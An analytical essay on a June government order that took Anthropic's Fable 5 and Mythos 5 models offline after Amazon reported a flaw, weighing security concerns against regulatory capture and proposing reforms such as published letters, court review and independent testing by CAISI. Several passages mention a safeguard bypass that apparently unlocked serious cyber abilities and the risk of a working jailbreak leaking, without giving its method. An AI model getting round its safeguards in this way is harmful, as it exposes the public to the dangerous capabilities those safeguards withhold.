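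Amazon's investment in Anthropic makes deliberate sabotage a poor explanation. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing a few weeks earlier and was worth more than $900 billion, according to Wingrove and Metz. A 5% fall in that valuation would have cost Amazon $4.5 billion for every tenth of the company it owned. To make up for that loss, Amazon would have had to expect a great deal of new business for its own models. Its staff may have found a flaw and reported it without expecting officials to take Anthropic's models down worldwide.

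An Amazon spokesperson told Axios that governments often "seek our counsel" on security risks and that the company does not discuss the details. The statement leaves open whether officials had asked for Amazon's opinion, although Axios's sources said Amazon made the call.

The other companies that called officials before the order may matter more than Amazon, but Axios did not name them. A competitor with no stake in Anthropic would have had a simpler motive than Amazon. Axios' *Scoop* reports that when Fable 5 disappeared, customers rushed to replace it with rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. But evidence that a company had a motive and called officials does not show what it asked for, so it does not meet Carpenter and Moss's third requirement.

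### Did officials have a grudge?

The administration had been feuding with Anthropic for months, most publicly over the Pentagon's use of Claude. Several details from June are consistent with the feud having affected the order, including the complaints about Anthropic's attitude and Amodei's hands-off role in the talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined Lutnick in calming the dispute. In late June, the return of Fable 5, Anthropic's main product, still needed approval from the National Security Agency and the Pentagon, which was fighting Anthropic in court.

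Most of these details also have an innocent explanation. The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon and an obvious place to find people who understand cyberattacks. A calmer negotiator can get a technical problem fixed faster. Neither side has reported that officials asked for anything unrelated to the models' safety during the June talks.

On June 26 Lutnick decided which organisations could regain access to Mythos 5. About 200 firms had used Mythos through Anthropic's own programme earlier that month, so his choices could help some companies and leave their competitors waiting. Anthropic described the chosen group as cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, which is a sensible order of priority. But officials do not seem to have published the criteria, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company was left off the list for a security reason.

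### The case that it was about security

Officials had reason to worry because Anthropic itself had warned about Mythos and an entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had earlier gained access. The public version had been available for two days when Amazon called, and a mistake might have been irreversible.

Anthropic's best technical argument was that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. A government official gave Axios a reasonable answer, which was that rival models were not a national security threat because none had reached the level of Mythos. On that view, a demonstration on easy targets was worrying because the same bypass might work on hard ones, though nobody has published a test showing that it did.

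Officials' reliance on Amazon is also weak evidence of bias. Moss and Carpenter summarise the political scientist Nolan McCarty's argument that regulators of very complex industries have to get specialised information from companies, so even regulators who are trying to serve the public can make decisions that seem to favour the industry.

OpenAI's treatment also supports the security explanation. OpenAI was on better terms with the administration, yet officials asked it to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks later. But that limit was much milder than the order against Anthropic. The administration may have learned from its first attempt or been gentler with a company it liked.

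The security worry was probably genuine, and the bad relations probably made the response harsher than necessary. The public evidence does not establish capture. Officials and companies presumably hold records that could settle much of the argument.

| Record | Would point to security | Would point to a rival or a grudge |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's evaluation, with dates | Tests before the order showed that the bypass unlocked serious abilities | No tests before the order, or results that matched Anthropic's |
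| Notes of the companies' calls | Callers described a flaw | Callers asked officials to take the models down |
| Tests of rival models | Officials tried the same technique and found less danger | Nobody tried it, or rivals failed without consequences |
| The approved list | Written criteria explain who was left off | Firms with political friends but no security role were on it |
| Notes of the settlement talks | Only safeguards and testing came up | Officials raised the Pentagon contract or other disputes |

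The comparable records about HPE became public because states could demand them in court. The one known lawsuit over the June order ended when access returned, so nobody gained the power to demand records about that order. A congressional committee could still ask for those records.

### Keeping the power without the abuse

The possibility of capture does not by itself justify abolishing the government's power to restrict AI models. Moss and Carpenter call capture weak if a regulation still does more good than harm, and strong if the public would be better off without it. Suppose a power to restrict models prevents $100 million of harm a year and costs $40 million to operate. If favouritism wastes another $30 million, the public still gains $30 million and should want the power repaired. The public should want the power replaced or abolished if favouritism wastes $70 million, because the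 result is then a net loss of $10 million.

**Publication.** The government sent the June 12 letter to Anthropic privately, and the public could read it only after Bloomberg published it on June 16, as Harvard Law Review noted. Officials could publish such letters themselves, with any secret details removed, and list the companies that had contacted them about the case. Such disclosure has limits, as HPE's incomplete list shows, and it works much better when somebody can check what a company has left out.

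**Court review** would protect a company from arbitrary restrictions better than it would protect the public from lax enforcement. A judge can strike down an order that officials can't justify, which reduces a. As Pitts found, a judge has much less power over officials who no longer want to act, so review has little effect on r. Congress would first have to remove the exemption that keeps most export control decisions out of court.

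**Third parties.** In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed that public interest groups see the same information as the regulator, take part in its negotiations with companies, and be able to sue if it failed to act. The states had the same information as the regulator in the HPE case, and in the Live Nation case their own right to sue let them continue after the federal government settled.

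An independent group of security researchers could fill this role for AI. Some members would need security clearances, and Anthropic would reasonably worry that a working jailbreak could leak. The group might also become too friendly with the companies or with officials. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed guarding against this by letting other groups compete for the role. That is harder in this field because few people have the necessary skills, and many of them have worked for the same few companies.

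If a company reports a flaw in a competitor's model, officials could try the same technique on every comparable model, including the complaining company's own. This would discourage malicious reports, place little burden on honest companies, and give officials a better answer to the charge of favouritism. The official who spoke to Axios said that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration. That requirement could apply equally to all companies if CAISI published a test for whether a model had reached that level.

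CAISI would need enough staff to run such tests quickly, so that officials could check a warning themselves and have less need to trust whoever gave it. Moss and Carpenter cite a comparison of federal agencies by Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who found that the more independent ones had built up their own scientific expertise.

In June, Anthropic and OpenAI were both pressing the administration to replace case-by-case decisions with a settled process. Anthropic wanted Congress to set that process in law and make it "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

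The Remote Access Security Act deals only with remote use. It would make some future restrictions easier to defend in court, but officials could show favouritism under a clearer legal power just as easily as under a doubtful one. Any bill that has not passed both chambers when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

A better law could let officials restrict a dangerous model at once but make the order expire after, say, 30 days unless they published their reasons and defended them before a judge. The June order lasted 18 days, so Anthropic might not have got its models back any sooner under such a law, but officials would have known from the start that they might have to produce their evidence.

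Such a law would also survive an election better than the June promises, which a new Commerce Secretary could let lapse without telling anyone. A new government could still decline to enforce the law, as the Justice Department did with its police cases. To guard against that, Congress would have to let others, such as state attorneys general, sue when federal officials did not.
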